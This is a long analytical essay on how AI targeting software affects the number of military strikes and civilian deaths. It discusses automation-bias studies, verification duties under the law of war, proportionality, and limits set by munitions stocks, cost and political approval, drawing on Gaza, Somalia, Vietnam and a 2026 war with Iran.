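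Kahn and colleagues count a failure to adopt correct advice as algorithm aversion, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. This probably overstates how much people distrusted the AI. Only about half the advice was correct, so if 44 percent of all trials count as aversion, the cadets kept their first answer in nearly nine out of ten trials with correct advice. In many of those trials, their first answer was presumably already right. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from the cadets' confidence in their own answers.

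The cadets switched answers 8.5 percent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested and 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' better judgement, but they cannot prove it, because the cadets also knew more about AI and the two surveys took place three years apart.

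### From a survey to an operations room

In the aircraft test, a wrong recommendation was as likely as a correct one. A useful targeting system will be right much more often, which can make its mistakes harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row has less reason to look closely at the next one.

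In the easier rounds of the aircraft test, on which the comparison of errors is based, participants could also find the answer themselves because the picture contained everything they needed. A reviewer of a target file often has nothing to compare it with. If the file calls a school a naval facility, he has to order a new image or search another database to discover the mistake.

Neither experiment reproduces the institution an officer works in. A cadet who rejects advice in a 12-minute survey doesn't have to explain himself to a colonel or worry, as Israeli targeting officers did, about producing too few targets. But a real officer knows that people will die if he is wrong, which could make him more careful than someone answering questions for course credit. Shereshevsky cites research suggesting that people are reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high.

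An army can also order its officers to trust the software. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures could do this even if no individual officer is biased. Abraham's sources described such a policy for Lavender in Gaza. Training officers to resist automation bias would do little about that kind of policy.

If overreliance played a part in Minab, it probably took a form that Kahn and colleagues did not test. They measured how often people followed wrong advice, but not how often people missed something because a system raised no alarm. A reviewer who sees no warning beside a building may conclude that it isn't a school when nobody has checked.

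### How software could reduce civilian deaths

Software could have found the school in Minab. Image models can compare new satellite pictures with old ones and mark any building with a new wall, a new entrance or a playground. A simpler program could match each aim point against public maps and lists of schools. These checks suit computers because they are repetitive and analysts struggle to find time for them. A command could run them every night on its whole target bank and send its analysts only the changes.

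Software does not have to be better than people to be useful here. According to Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent in bad conditions such as poor weather. Livingstone (2026) reports these figures in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, an article that Air Force Times also carried. If Maven replaced the analysts, it would make more mistakes. But if both examined each object, and their errors were independent, they would both be wrong in only

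$0.40 \times 0.16 = 0.064$

or about 6 percent of cases. The real figure would be higher, because smoke or camouflage can mislead both. Exactly one of them would be right in about 43 percent of cases, and someone would have to settle each disagreement. A second reader therefore adds to the work of verification before it reduces mistakes. The Pentagon's figures are also old for this technology, and newer models may disagree with analysts much less often.

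The labour for checking could come from target generation. Suppose a headquarters has 100 people working eight hours a day, and each target takes 20 hours of work to find and 4 to check. They produce about 33 targets a day. If software cuts the finding time to one hour, the headquarters can use the saved time in different ways.

| Use of the saved time (invented figures) | Hours of checking per target | Targets per day |
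|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 4 | 33 |
| All of it on checking | 23 | 33 |
| Twice as much checking as before | 8 | 89 |
| All of it on more targets | 4 | 160 |

If the headquarters keeps producing 33 targets a day, it can check each one for almost six times as long, and total harm should fall unless the extra checking finds nothing. If it doubles the time spent checking each target and produces 89 a day, deaths per strike must fall by more than 62 percent before total deaths go down, assuming the force strikes every target. If it produces 160 a day with no extra checking, deaths per strike must fall by 79 percent, and all of the improvement must come from the software or from better weapons.

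AI lowers total harm only if it reduces deaths per strike by a larger factor than it increases the number of strikes. Better verification can achieve only part of that reduction, because it mainly prevents attacks on the wrong people and places. It would not save the neighbours when a commander decides to attack a real fighter at home.

Finding civilians also helps only if the commander wants to avoid harming them. For instance, officers could equally have used Israel's "Where's Daddy?" program to decide when to delay a strike.

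### Whether AI has reduced deaths so far

Israel's 2021 war in Gaza is the optimists' strongest evidence. The army already had its targeting directorate by then. It attacked slightly more targets a day than in 2014, but the number of Palestinians killed per day fell by almost half. Better intelligence may well have contributed, but so may Israel's decisions not to send in ground troops and to evacuate tower blocks before bombing them. Deaths per target rose again in 2023 under looser rules, even though the software was more advanced.

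By contrast, Shabibi reported that both strikes and civilian deaths per strike rose in Somalia after Maven arrived. Looser rules probably explain much of the change.

Neither case shows what a military could achieve if it used AI mainly for verification. A command could test this in peacetime by running change detection on a randomly chosen half of its target bank, then counting how many schools, clinics and homes analysts removed from each half.

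The American military may not have used the labour it saved for checking. After the strike on Minab, more than 45 Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth about an office that Congress had required the Pentagon to set up to reduce civilian casualties. According to an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald, they were concerned that the Pentagon had hollowed out the office, and said that cuts to budgets and staff had deprived commands of the resources to prevent such harm. If they are right, the Pentagon cut the staff who look for civilians while giving commanders faster ways to find targets.

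## What the law of war limits, and what it leaves open

If a staff checks its files thoroughly and finds 1,000 lawful targets, nothing in the law of war stops the commander from attacking all of them, because the law's main rules apply to each attack separately. Those rules can still affect the number of strikes indirectly, since some of them require work that takes time.

Most of the written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Among the states whose wars matter here, the United States and Iran signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel and Somalia have not joined. The Protocol also mainly covers wars between states, but governments usually treat the fighting against the Islamic State or al-Shabaab as a conflict with an armed group.

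These states must still follow customary law, the rules that states generally observe and accept as binding. This includes the duty to distinguish military targets from civilians and the ban on excessive civilian harm. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) says the duty to verify targets is likely customary too, in both international and non-international armed conflicts.

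| Rule | Articles of Protocol I | What an attacker must do | Effect on the number of strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 52(2) | Attack only fighters and military objectives | Excludes some targets but sets no maximum |
| Proportionality | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | Refrain if the expected civilian harm is excessive | Excludes some attacks but sets no total |
| Constant care | 57(1) | Take care to spare civilians in all operations | Sets no number |
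| Verification | 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to check the target | Can hold strikes to what the staff can check |
| Choice of method | 57(2)(a)(ii) | Choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm | May delay or prevent a strike |
| Choice of target | 57(3) | Pick the least dangerous of several similar targets | Matters only if the force has to choose |

The last rule ought to become more useful as software finds more targets. A force that knows of 50 similar rocket launchers can pick the ten farthest from any houses. But if it has the weapons to attack all 50, it no longer has to choose.

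### How many targets the definition allows

An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law stresses that both conditions must be met.

The second condition can shorten a target list during a war. In Kosovo, NATO aircraft that had no better targets sometimes bombed barracks that Serb troops had left two weeks earlier. It is hard to see what definite advantage those attacks offered, unless NATO expected the troops to return or the enemy to use the buildings again.

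No similar condition protects individual enemy soldiers. Apart from medics, chaplains and those already out of the fight, they are lawful targets at any time. Lawyers disagree about which members of an armed group count as fighters, but if a group has 30,000 fighters, all of them are lawful targets, just as they were before anyone had software to find them.

A loose reading of the definition of a military objective also adds targets. Israeli officers described looking for tower blocks in which half a floor could be linked to Hamas. Some lawyers would treat such a tower as a single military objective. Others would count the remaining flats as civilian property, whose destruction the attacker must weigh against the military value of the half floor.

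### A thousand lawful attacks

The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Sari's *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* describes it as an absolute ceiling on the civilian harm expected from an attack. Gillard's *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (2018) says that a force must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the attack would break the rule.

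The treaty gives no figure for what counts as excessive. An attack below a casualty threshold of five can still be unlawful, because even two expected deaths may be too many if the target is nearly worthless. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that AI tools may turn this judgement into a calculation, and sees the American cutoff value as an earlier step in the same direction.

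Now suppose a force makes 1,000 attacks in a week. Each should kill two civilians, and each target is important enough to make two deaths lawful. The expected total is

$1{,}000 \times 2 = 2{,}000 \text{ civilian deaths}$

Each reviewer compared two expected deaths with the value of one target, and nobody had to ask whether 2,000 deaths were excessive for what the 1,000 attacks would achieve together. If human analysts had found only ten such targets that week, the same rule, applied just as carefully, would have led to 20 expected deaths.

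Some kinds of harm also grow faster than the number of attacks. A town might have ten pumping stations, each next to a military site, and need only one of them to supply its water. If ten officers each review an attack on a different site in the same hour, each may assume that the other nine stations will keep working, and the town loses its water. If they reviewed the attacks one after another, the tenth officer could see the danger, provided the damage reports had reached him. A force making 1,000 strikes in a day has to review many of them at the same time.

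The existing rule covers part of this problem. *Strategic Proportionality* (Lubell and Cohen, 2020) reports growing acceptance that commanders must count long-term effects they can reasonably expect. Mental harm is harder to count because it often results from months of bombardment, and nobody can assign it to one attack.

The military value of a target can also change. If the enemy has lost most of its missile launchers and has no crews for the rest, destroying one more may achieve so little that two civilian deaths would now be excessive. The proportionality rule should therefore become stricter in practice as some kinds of target lose their value, but only if someone updates the target files, because a file from before the war may still describe the launcher as a top priority.

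### Judging a whole campaign

Lawyers agree that the "attack" to be judged for proportionality is larger than a single strike but smaller than an entire campaign, according to Gillard's *Reflections on "Incidental Harm"* (2018). When they ratified the Protocol, several states declared that they would judge the military advantage of an attack as a whole. A raid by 12 aircraft on one airfield can therefore count as one attack. But a government must count deaths and military advantage for the same attack. If it sets the benefits of 100 raids against the deaths in one, almost any raid will look proportionate.

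Lubell and Cohen want governments to compare a war's overall harm with its strategic aims for as long as the war lasts. They propose this as a rule for the law to adopt, although they think its foundations already exist. Critics of Israel's earlier wars in Gaza pointed to the total number of civilian deaths. Israel replied that if it could justify the deaths in each operation, the law did not require it to assess the total. Lubell and Cohen accept that this might satisfy the current rule, which is why they want another. A campaign-wide test could include mental harm, a ruined economy or an epidemic that follows the destruction of infrastructure.

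But the same test could also justify more force, because it would let a government count benefits that the current rule excludes or may exclude, such as relief for its own people from constant fear of rockets. Attacking states tend to prefer a campaign-wide assessment, according to an article in JUSTICE, the journal of an association of Jewish lawyers, because attacks that kill few civilians can then offset those that kill many. If nine attacks kill nobody and a tenth kills 60 people for very little gain, the average is only six deaths per attack.

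That objection is decisive against replacing the current rule with a campaign-wide test, but much weaker against adding such a test to it. If every attack still had to pass the existing test, the new one could forbid more attacks but could not excuse any that are now illegal. It would still be very hard to apply. Lawyers already disagree about how many civilian deaths destroying one headquarters can justify, and a government that believes it is fighting for survival may accept almost any total across a campaign.

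Under current law, a high death toll can still be evidence that something is wrong. If staffs estimated 2,000 deaths and 8,000 people died, their method was probably unsound, and a commander who knows this can't keep relying on it. The duty of constant care provides some legal basis for counting total deaths, because it covers military operations generally and not just attacks. But the duty doesn't specify a total at which the bombing must stop.

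### Whether soldiers are protected from unnecessary killing

Proportionality protects only civilians. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published guidance on civilians who take part in fighting. One section proposed that force against people whom an army may lawfully attack should not exceed what is actually necessary for a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances. One example was an unarmed man in a restaurant who is passing targeting information to an enemy air force by phone. If the army firmly controls the area, it may be able to arrest him without extra risk, and in that case it should not kill him. The ICRC expected this limit to matter much less in large battles.

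Ryan Goodman, a law professor at New York University, defended a narrow duty to capture enemy soldiers rather than kill them in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* (2013). He relied partly on records of the treaty negotiations in the 1970s. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions protects anyone "in the power of" an adversary, and Goodman argued that this can include a defenceless soldier whom nobody has yet captured. He also read the old ban on unnecessary suffering as forbidding troops to kill when capture would plainly achieve the same result. This duty would not require troops to take additional risks.

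Michael Schmitt, an American military lawyer and scholar, replied that there is no general duty to capture. He agreed that the law may protect a soldier who is truly at the enemy's mercy, but he thought the existing rules on surrender and capture were enough. He argued that states had already balanced military necessity against humanity when they wrote the specific rules, so lawyers could not use necessity as a further test. W. Hays Parks, a former Pentagon lawyer, accused the ICRC of applying police standards to combat. He argued that soldiers under fire cannot be expected to work out the least force that would be enough.

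Schmitt and Parks make the stronger case about what states have accepted. Armies have long treated enemy soldiers as targets whether or not they pose an immediate threat, and the American manual on the law of war rejects a general duty to use the least harmful means. Goodman's narrow claim is more persuasive, since an army gains almost nothing by killing someone who is already helpless and easy to capture.

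Even if every state accepted Goodman's version, most air campaigns would change little, because aircraft can't take prisoners. It also wouldn't have protected the half-dressed soldier whom Orwell spared. He was running along his own trench, where nobody could have captured him, and he could have been shooting again within minutes. The ICRC's wording is broader, but it doesn't limit the total number of soldiers an army may kill, because weakening the enemy is a legitimate military purpose and each soldier's death contributes to it. To limit the total, a court would have to ask whether winning the war required each death, and neither Goodman nor the ICRC proposed such a test.

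### Limits from the law on resort to force

A separate body of law, based on the United Nations Charter and custom, governs when a state may use force at all. A state acting in self-defence may use only force that is necessary and proportionate to that purpose. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, explains that both requirements apply throughout the fighting and to the defensive operation as a whole. They are the closest existing law comes to a cumulative limit. They also cover harm to soldiers and military property, so they could protect the enemy soldiers whom Shany and Shereshevsky worry about.

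The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, has applied the proportionality requirement to whole operations. In 1988 a mine badly damaged an American warship without killing anyone. The United States responded with an operation that destroyed Iranian oil platforms, two frigates and several other vessels and aircraft. In its *Oil Platforms* judgment of 2003, the court said it could not "close its eyes to the scale of the whole operation" when assessing the attack on the platforms, and found the response disproportionate.

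The court has also considered how long a state fights and how far from its own territory. In 1986 it found that the United States had continued its action against Nicaragua long after any armed attack by Nicaragua could reasonably be expected. In 2005 it ruled against Uganda, which claimed to be stopping cross-border raids but had seized towns and airports in the Democratic Republic of the Congo hundreds of kilometres from the border.

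How many strikes this law allows depends mostly on what the defender may try to achieve. Most scholars judge the response against the aim of stopping the attack, not against the attack's size. A small raid may therefore justify a larger response if nothing less would stop the raids. Roscini notes doubts that self-defence could ever justify destroying all of an enemy's armed forces or overthrowing its government. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein, by contrast, held that once self-defence becomes a full war, the defender may fight on until the enemy is totally defeated. On that view, the law would hardly limit the total number of strikes.

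Enforcement during a war is rare. The Court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and it ruled on the 1988 attack 15 years later. Iran received no compensation because the Court found that the attacks had not broken the particular treaty on which Iran based its claim. The UN Security Council could act much sooner, but the United States can veto any resolution against itself or Israel.

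A military headquarters also has no obvious place to check whether the whole war has gone beyond self-defence. The lawyer who reviews a strike on a house can compare its file with the rules on attacks, but he cannot answer that wider question. Ministers could, but many lawyers and governments apply the law of self-defence mainly to the decision to start fighting. Lubell and Cohen expect that once a war has begun, each side will assume it may use as much force as it likes within the rules for individual attacks. It is also unclear how far the law of self-defence covers wars with armed groups, especially inside a state's own territory.

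Counting strikes adds little if the state had no right to use force. If the United States and Israel had no valid claim of self-defence when they attacked Iran, every strike broke this law, however carefully the staff had chosen the targets.

### Whether faster software increases the duty to check

The duty to verify comes closest to limiting the number of strikes. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. If doubt remains about whether a person is a civilian, or whether soldiers are using a school or a home, the Protocol requires the attacker to presume that the person or building is protected. A force that can properly check 40 targets a day should therefore not attack 400, even if its software has found them.

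"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf reads this to mean that an attacker must take a precaution if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantage. He counts lost output as a disadvantage, since the same staff will get through fewer targets if they spend longer on each.

This makes it hard to say what happens when AI saves staff time. In the invented headquarters of 100 people, software cuts the work of finding a target from 20 hours to one, while checking it takes four. Before the software, doubling the checking time would have reduced the 33 targets produced each day by about 5. With the software, it reduces the daily total of 160 by 71. The loss is larger because each hour spent on extra checking could now produce more targets.

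But with twice the checking, the headquarters would still produce 89 targets a day, well over double its old output, and the 71 it gave up would tend to be less valuable. A commander could hardly call the extra checking impracticable. The duty to check targets should therefore grow when software frees staff time, unless the additional targets are urgent or unusually important. This is an inference from the word "feasible", and a government could answer that the rule lets it value those 71 targets more highly.

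The case is stronger for precautions that a force takes once for a whole system. Suppose that testing and correcting a program takes 500 staff hours and cuts wrong identifications from 2 percent to 1 percent. Those same 500 hours prevent one mistake if the program identifies 100 targets, and 100 mistakes if it identifies 10,000. Wolf names measuring the rate of wrong identifications as the first possible precaution, because without that measurement nobody can judge whether further precautions are worthwhile. An article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog likewise argues from the Minab strike that a force using AI must take steps to ensure that the system is accurate and reliable.

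Requiring a higher score from a program such as Lavender would also spare civilians, but the military would miss more fighters. In Wolf's hypothetical example, a strict standard makes 99 percent of identifications correct but misses half of the real fighters. A looser standard finds more fighters but wrongly marks more civilians. Wolf thinks commanders may weigh the missed fighters against the added risk to civilians, as long as the method still distinguishes fighters from civilians well enough to be lawful.

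### Whether a chosen pace can excuse thin checking

After more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warned that such a pace could overwhelm a military's practical ability to verify targets. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for checking cannot use the shortage as an excuse. On this view, a government could not defend itself by saying that the law requires only feasible checks and that little is feasible in 86 seconds.

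Speed sometimes has military value in itself. If a launcher is about to fire on a town, a force trying to stop it must act before it fires. A force may also have good reason to strike 200 air-defence sites at once, because the crews of any sites left until the next day could move them or shoot down its aircraft. In such cases, a short final check may be all that is feasible on the day of the attack.

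A reason to keep the later checks short does not by itself justify shortening the earlier ones. Article 57 applies to people who plan attacks as well as those who order them, and American commanders had spent months or years planning the opening strikes on Iran. Wolf cites a committee of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held that commanders must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about potential targets. The file on the Minab school had reportedly been wrong for at least six years, so the United States had time to correct it before choosing the pace of the first day's strikes.

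## Weapons, money and political approval as limits

A force with thousands of verified, lawful targets still needs weapons to hit them, money to replace those weapons, and leaders who want the attacks to go ahead. Some of these limits are much firmer than others, and several are weaker than they appear.

### How long a missile stock lasts

After a month of bombing over Kosovo in 1999, the US Air Force was running short of cruise missiles and all-weather guided bombs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Assumptions Fall in Kosovo* (1999). Yet the campaign grew from 48 strike sorties a day in the first week to more than 600 sorties a day, though the later figure may include flights that carried no bombs.

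The war on Iran allows a rough calculation of how long such weapons last:

$\text{days} = \frac{\text{stock}}{\text{targets per day} \times \text{weapons per target}}$

Small Wars Journal's *The U.S. Munitions Problem* (2026) gives a prewar stock of at least 3,100 Tomahawks, which American ships and submarines fire. It also lists 4,400 JASSMs, long-range missiles that aircraft launch. The table uses CSIS's estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day and assumes one missile per target.

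| Missile | Prewar stock | Days at 300 targets | Days at 500 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | 3,100 | 10 | 6 |
| JASSM | 4,400 | 15 | 9 |
| Both | 7,500 | 25 | 15 |

If each target took two missiles, the stocks would last half as long. CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* counted only about 3,500 JASSMs, enough for 7 to 12 days.

The stocks lasted longer than this because most targets did not require such a missile. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* reports that American forces used more than 1,000 Tomahawks and about 1,100 JASSMs in the 39 days before the April ceasefire, and struck over 13,000 targets. The missiles therefore hit at most about one target in six. Once Iran's air defences were weak enough, American aircraft switched to ordinary bombs fitted with satellite guidance kits, which the United States has in plenty. Each costs less than $100,000, while a JASSM with the same 1,000-pound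 payload costs $2.6 million.

A shortage of long-range missiles firmly limits the use of force only while the enemy can shoot down aircraft. It would restrain a war with China far more than it restrained the one with Iran, and it hardly matters against an armed group with no air defences. Missiles can also run short in one region before the national stock runs out. Ships cannot reload Tomahawks at sea, and CSIS thinks the 1,000 fired may have been nearly all the Tomahawks within range of Iran.

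Replacing the missiles can take years. Park, in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, expects the Tomahawk stock to return to its prewar level in late 2030. American orders for Tomahawks averaged 86 a year over the past decade, and the manufacturer has recently made fewer than 200 a year. At 300 targets a day, a year's output would last less than a day. The JASSM stock should recover within about a year because the Air Force had been buying nearly 500 annually. In November 2026 Congress's auditors found that the Pentagon had no overarching plan to rebuild its stocks, as John (2026) reports in *The Iran war drained U.S. missile stocks needed to deter China*.

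A shortage of precise weapons, like a shortage of targets, can make bombing cruder without reducing the amount of it. An air force that uses up its guided bombs may still have unguided ones. In December 2023, CNN reported an American intelligence estimate that 40 to 45 percent of the air-to-ground munitions Israel had used in Gaza were unguided, although Israel may have had reasons other than a shortage for using them.

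### Money

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that American combat operations against Iran had cost about $38 billion by September (Oliverio, 2026, *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors*), including $21.7 billion to replace munitions (CNA, 2026, *Iran war has cost US military US$38 bn*). Each further month at the war's reduced pace would add $2 billion to $3 billion (Popli, 2026, *Iran War Has Cost U.S. Nearly $40 Billion and Fueled Inflation*). That is about 2 percent of the $125 billion a month the Pentagon would spend under its $1.5 trillion request for 2027.

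The opening was far more expensive. FPRI's *Over 5000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026) estimates that the United States and its partners used about 5,197 munitions in four days, which would cost $10 billion to $16 billion to replace. CSIS put the total cost of the war at $11.3 billion by day 6 and $16.5 billion by day 12, so the average daily cost fell from about $1.9 billion in the first six days to $0.9 billion in the next six. Yet the official totals imply that the number of targets American forces struck each day fell only from roughly 490 to 450. Part of the saving came from using cheaper bombs, and part from having far fewer Iranian missiles and drones to shoot down.

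Money restrains bombing more effectively when a legislature withholds it on purpose. In 1973 the US Congress ended the American bombing of Cambodia by cutting off funds for combat in Indochina from 15 August, a decision that had little to do with the price of bombs.

### Cheap drones

Ukraine shows how quickly a shortage of weapons can disappear for some kinds of target. Ukrainian officials reported that the country made about 2.2 million drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025. Pilots steer these small drones using live video from their cameras and usually crash them into the target. Most cost a few hundred dollars each.

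A supply of 4.5 million a year is about 12,300 a day. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI reported in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of such drones failed to reach their targets. If between 20 and 40 percent get through, the supply still allows

$12{,}300 \times 0.2 \approx 2{,}500 \quad \text{to} \quad 12{,}300 \times 0.4 \approx 4{,}900 \text{ hits a day}$

which is at least five times the pace of the American campaign in Iran, though destroying one vehicle may take several hits. These drones fly only about 20 miles, so they are useful mainly near a front line, and each flight needs a trained pilot.

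The United States has copied an Iranian design to make LUCAS, a cheap drone with a much longer range of about 500 miles. CSIS's unit costs can be used to compare the cost of 500 strikes a day for a year, assuming one weapon per strike.

| Weapon | Cost of one | Cost of 182,500 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | $2.6 million | about $475 billion | Years to build |
| Guided 1,000-pound bomb | under $100,000 | under $18.3 billion | Aircraft must fly close |
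| LUCAS drone | $35,000 | about $6.4 billion | 40-pound warhead |

A 40-pound warhead can destroy a car, a missile launcher or a room, the sort of small target that AI finds in large numbers, but it will not bring down a large bridge or collapse a deep tunnel. It should also kill fewer people nearby than a large bomb would, which could offset some of the harm from more strikes.

American forces used some LUCAS drones against Iran but did not have enough for large salvos. *There's no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles* (Novelly and Williams, 2026) reports that experts do not expect low-cost weapons to fix the munitions shortage immediately. The supply of weapons will therefore probably still limit long-range attacks on well-defended countries for a few years.

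### Targets the White House held back in North Vietnam

The American military had the weapons to bomb North Vietnam, and in August 1964 the Joint Chiefs of Staff completed a list of 94 targets, including airfields, bridges, railway yards, oil stores and factories. Curtis LeMay, who led the Air Force, wanted to destroy them within weeks. President Lyndon Johnson instead chose a gradual campaign, Rolling Thunder, which lasted from March 1965 until the end of October 1968.

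The Chiefs sent proposals to Washington's civilian leaders, at first for one week of bombing at a time. In the first weeks, Washington also set the day of each attack. Johnson usually chose the targets over lunch on Tuesdays with a few advisers, including his secretaries of state and defense. They weighed each target's military value against the danger to aircrews, the likely civilian deaths and the risk of widening the war. No military officer regularly attended the lunches until late 1967.

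Most early targets were in the southern part of the country, and Johnson let the bombers move north slowly. He approved attacks on the main oil stores near Hanoi and Haiphong in June 1966, and on power stations, a steelworks and fighter airfields in 1967. Attacks around the two cities and along the Chinese border required special permission. In August 1967 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, told senators that the president had approved 302 of the 359 targets the Chiefs had recommended. The need for political approval had delayed most of the attacks the Chiefs wanted, but by then it had prevented only about one in six.

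Johnson most feared that China would enter the war, as it had in Korea. He had good reason to worry. Historians working from Chinese records later found that China sent about 320,000 soldiers to North Vietnam between 1965 and 1969, mainly anti-aircraft crews and engineers. Johnson also worried about sinking Soviet ships at Haiphong and about opinion abroad, and he wanted to keep some targets in reserve as a threat.

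The bombing was still enormous. Mark Clodfelter's *The Limits of Air Power* (1989) gives a total of 643,000 tons, more than four times the 137,000 tons that American bombers aimed at Japanese cities and industrial targets in the Second World War. Pentagon figures show 63,000 tons in 1965, 136,000 in 1966 and 226,000 in 1967. Most of the bombs did not fall on targets individually approved at the Tuesday lunches. Within approved areas, pilots could patrol roads, railways and rivers and attack the trucks, trains and boats they found. Leaders tightly controlled strikes on named targets but let these patrols grow to about three quarters of the campaign.

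Political control of Rolling Thunder probably did more to protect cities than to reduce the bombing. One American estimate put the number of civilians killed at 52,000, or about one for every 12 tons of bombs. The bombing of Japan, including the atomic bombs, killed more than twenty times as many per ton. Some of the difference comes from firebombs and Japan's crowded wooden cities, but Johnson also refused to let his bombers burn Hanoi.

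When President Johnson stopped bombing North Vietnam in 1968, the Air Force sent many more of its aircraft against Laos, where North Vietnam's supply routes ran. An American diplomat there later told senators that the planes could not be left sitting around. Political leaders who rule out targets in one country may therefore reduce the total bombing less than they expect, unless they also limit the number of flights.

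Many officers blamed the campaign's failure on the slow release of targets. North Vietnam had time to build strong air defences, and by the time Johnson approved attacks on its main oil stores, it had spread much of the fuel around the country in drums. But North Vietnam had little industry, and its weapons came from China and the Soviet Union, so it is far from certain that bombing all 94 targets in the first month would have ended the war.

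### Why leaders delegate approval

Reviewing 300 targets a day at five minutes each would have taken President Johnson 25 hours. So leaders who want hundreds of strikes a day have to approve whole classes of target and let lower-ranking officers decide individual cases.

In *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, Hart (2025) argues for doing this in advance. NATO struggled to attack 20 to 30 targets a day in Libya in 2011, and he attributes much of the difficulty to its targeting process. Against an enemy as strong as Russia, he expects hundreds of targets a day, with commanders sometimes cut off from headquarters. He proposes a "command rheostat" that keeps tight control over targets that carry a risk of nuclear escalation but lets front-line units attack artillery without asking permission. In some cases he would allow attacks with no direct human involvement. Hart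 is a retired British air vice-marshal who advises Oracle, a company that sells the kind of computing he recommends, but his point that commanders may lose contact with headquarters does not depend on that.

In the model, delegation raises $A$, which increases the number of strikes if approval was the binding limit. In Somalia, American strikes rose sharply after Washington let lower-ranking officers approve them under looser rules. Delegation also changes what the person approving a strike is likely to know. A colonel near the front may know better than a president whether a family lives in a house, but is less likely to know that a strike would upset peace talks. And if 20 colonels each approve 15 strikes, none of them has to consider all 300 together.

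Officers concluded from Vietnam that presidents should not pick targets. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush left most of the choices in Iraq to his commanders. But leaders can take back the power to approve targets. After American bombs killed families sheltering in a Baghdad bunker, senior generals began to review proposed targets in the city, and attacks there nearly stopped for a time.

Some political limits hold no matter how many targets software finds. A leader can exclude a district, a type of building or all strikes above a set number with a single order. Johnson's restricted areas around Hanoi and Haiphong took up none of his time on days when pilots stayed out of them. The effect of such an order depends on how many exceptions the leader grants, and Johnson granted more each year.

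### Retaliation, allies and public opinion

By 24 July 2026 Iran had been attacking American bases in four countries for two weeks, and one missile had killed three soldiers in Jordan. That day President Trump met his advisers to discuss a much larger attack on Iran. General Caine had advised him that it was feasible but could dangerously reduce the supply of interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming missiles, according to Ynet's *Trump holds off major Iran escalation after Pentagon warns of interceptor shortage* (2026). Trump put the plan aside. By August the United States had fired more than 1,500 Patriot interceptors and had fewer than 830 left, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026).

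Unnamed officials, who gave the account of the meeting, said Trump's advisers also weighed a refugee crisis and damage to the world economy and to relations with Gulf allies. The Jerusalem Post's *US officials claim munitions shortage wouldn't hinder renewed Iran strikes* reports that Trump denied a munitions shortage was the reason. But Gulf News' *US faces munitions shortfall after Iran war. What happens now?* (2026) noted in September that American forces had not resumed attacks on the scale of the first day.

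If the officials are right, a shortage of defensive missiles prevented an attack for which the United States had plenty of bombs. More interceptors would then make larger attacks easier to order, even though they are defensive. Lockheed Martin plans to raise production of Patriot interceptors from about 600 a year to 2,000 by 2030, so this restraint may not last, and it may fail sooner. In November, when *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026) described a few stocks as critically short, Trump was considering whether to resume the war. Fear of retaliation also protects only those who can hit back hard, which al-Shabaab cannot do to the United States.

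Allies can veto targets, as some did in 1999, and can also refuse the use of their bases. CSIS points out that ships can fire Tomahawks without another country's permission, while the Army's ground-launched missiles need friendly territory within range. Arms suppliers have some influence too. In May 2024 the Biden administration held back a shipment to Israel that included 1,800 bombs of 2,000 pounds each, because it opposed a full assault on the crowded city of Rafah. Israel continued the war with other weapons, and Trump released the large bombs in January 2025.

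Public opinion can restrain the use of force or encourage it. The senators who questioned McNamara in 1967 wanted heavier bombing, and Johnson released more targets around the time of their hearings. The following March, after a major communist offensive had shaken American confidence in the war, he stopped the bombing over most of North Vietnam. Voters tolerate air campaigns more easily because they usually kill few of the attacker's own people, but these campaigns can hurt voters in other ways. Popli reports that the Congressional Budget Office found the war on Iran had added to American inflation.

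### The falling value of each further target

Staffs try to attack the most valuable targets first, so a commander who weighed every strike would stop when the next target was worth less than the combined expense, danger to his crews and political damage of attacking it. Suppose the first target is worth 1,000 units, the second 500, and the $n$th $1{,}000/n$. If the expense, danger and damage total 10 units per strike, he stops after 100 targets. If software and cheap drones reduce that total to 2 units, he stops after 500, and the additional 400 are each worth less than any he would have attacked before.

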